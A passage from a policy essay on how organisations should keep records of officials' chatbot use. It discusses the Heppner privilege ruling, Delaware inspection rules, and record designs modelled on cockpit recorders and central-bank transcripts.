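Officials and executives may worry more about lawyers than about journalists. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explained why a criminal defendant could not keep his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from the government. FBI agents who searched Heppner's home took about 31 documents recording these exchanges. He had created them after receiving a grand jury subpoena, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026).

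Heppner's lawyers argued that he had entered information he learned from them into Claude, used it to prepare to talk to them, and later given them the results. They conceded that they had not told him to use it. According to Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI*, attorney-client privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, confidential, and made to get legal advice, and Rakoff concluded that the chats failed at least two of these three conditions. He also refused to protect them as work product, material prepared for litigation.

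This ruling came from one trial judge and concerned a public chatbot. He knew of no earlier case on the question. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists another case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected AI-assisted work product, and suggests that courts may treat business tools differently if they come with promises of confidentiality.

Even so, the ruling gives people a reason to be careful. If the minister asks her ministry's lawyer whether the shipping company could sue, privilege will normally protect the conversation, whereas asking a public chatbot may create evidence for the company. Asking the lawyer is sensible, but a less scrupulous ministry could route ordinary policy questions through its lawyers just to hide them. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* quotes the judge's remark that Claude might, in other circumstances,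 have functioned like a professional working as "a lawyer's agent". That remark could encourage ministries to involve lawyers for this purpose.

The case also gives staff less reason to take their questions to a chatbot their employer doesn't log. Heppner used a chatbot outside any employer's logging system, and investigators still obtained the conversations. A ministry could usefully tell its staff that using a personal account does not reliably keep their conversations from investigators.

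In March 2025, by contrast, Delaware narrowed the company records that shareholders can normally inspect when they suspect wrongdoing. These are now mainly formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials that directors received for a decision. A court can order more only if the shareholder meets a demanding test or the company lacks basic records such as minutes.

An AI briefing given to the whole board would probably count as board material, while a director's own questions to a chatbot probably would not. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep proper minutes, which helps prevent shareholders from obtaining informal messages. It also gives directors a reason not to raise their doubts in board meetings. Shareholders who sue can still demand documents under the ordinary rules of evidence.

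### Ways to protect frank questions

An organisation can reduce the chilling effect by limiting who reads the sensitive parts of a record, when they read them, and what they can do with them. Each limit makes the record less effective for at least one of its four purposes: deterring careless reliance on AI, detecting tampering, justifying decisions and learning from errors.

| Design | What it mainly gives up | What it keeps |
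|---|---|---|
| Release after a delay | Justification, until the release date | Tamper detection, and learning by internal reviewers |
| Access for safety investigators only | Most deterrence, and public justification | Learning and tamper detection |
| Sealed content with a published hash | Learning and justification, until someone opens it | Proof that nobody has changed the content |
| Unlogged exploration, then a logged briefing | Tamper detection and learning for the early stage | Justification of the final decision |

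Delaying release is the simplest option, but at the Fed, members became more guarded even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. A ministry might do better to tie the release to events. Prat argues that advice should stay private until people can see its results, and notes that Sweden lets the public see working papers only once the authority has carried out its decision. The port ministry could hold back the prompts until it has the laboratory results and has reopened the port, but it would have to release the minister's reasons earlier because the shipping company needs them in time to sue.

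The rules for cockpit voice recorders are a model for restricting how records are used. American law forbids the accident investigation board to publish the recordings, though the board can release relevant parts of a transcript. Courts can order access only under tight conditions, and the aviation regulator cannot use a recording to fine a pilot. An equivalent rule for decision records would let a reviewer use the minister's prompts to find out what went wrong, but not pass them to her party, her opponents or a disciplinary panel.

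Airlines have used cockpit voice recorders for decades, but the comparison makes the idea look better than it is, because the minister, unlike a pilot, can leave the room to have a frank conversation. Restrictions on recordings can also go too far. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, investigators found that the recorder, which kept only the last two hours, had recorded over the whole event.

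Sealing the content and publishing its hash keeps the prompts private, but how much this reassures the minister depends on who can unseal them. If any judge can order the ministry to do so, she may be as cautious as if there were no seal, because hashing a document doesn't make it privileged. Splitting the key between an archivist and an independent inspector would at least stop her political rivals from opening the record on their own.

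The last design lets people think before the log starts. The Bank of England's interest rate committee works similarly. Members debate freely on the first day of their meeting and mostly read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues support this arrangement because members who have already prepared their statements have little opportunity to conform, while publishing the first day could make the debate sterile. They base this view on the Fed's results rather than on a test of the Bank's system.

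FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that the National Archives exempts AI use for "personal convenience", so American agencies can already keep some AI use off the record.

But an investigator who sees only the second day's script will overestimate how much people agreed. Meade (2005) cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found a dissent rate of 40% in the justices' private votes and 9% in their official decisions. In the port case, leaving the exploration unlogged would also hide any answers the adviser discarded.

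The ministry could close most of that gap by keeping the minister's private questions separate from the work on her briefing. She could ask them in a tool that saves no text, as long as nobody pastes its output into an official document. The log would include her first estimate and every run that contributes to the briefing. This relies on trust, since nobody can check what she asked in private, but a minister who is allowed to ask naive questions privately has less reason to ask them on her phone. The ministry could introduce the private tool in half its offices, chosen at random, and use the coin-toss survey to see whether staff there were less likely to use outside tools.
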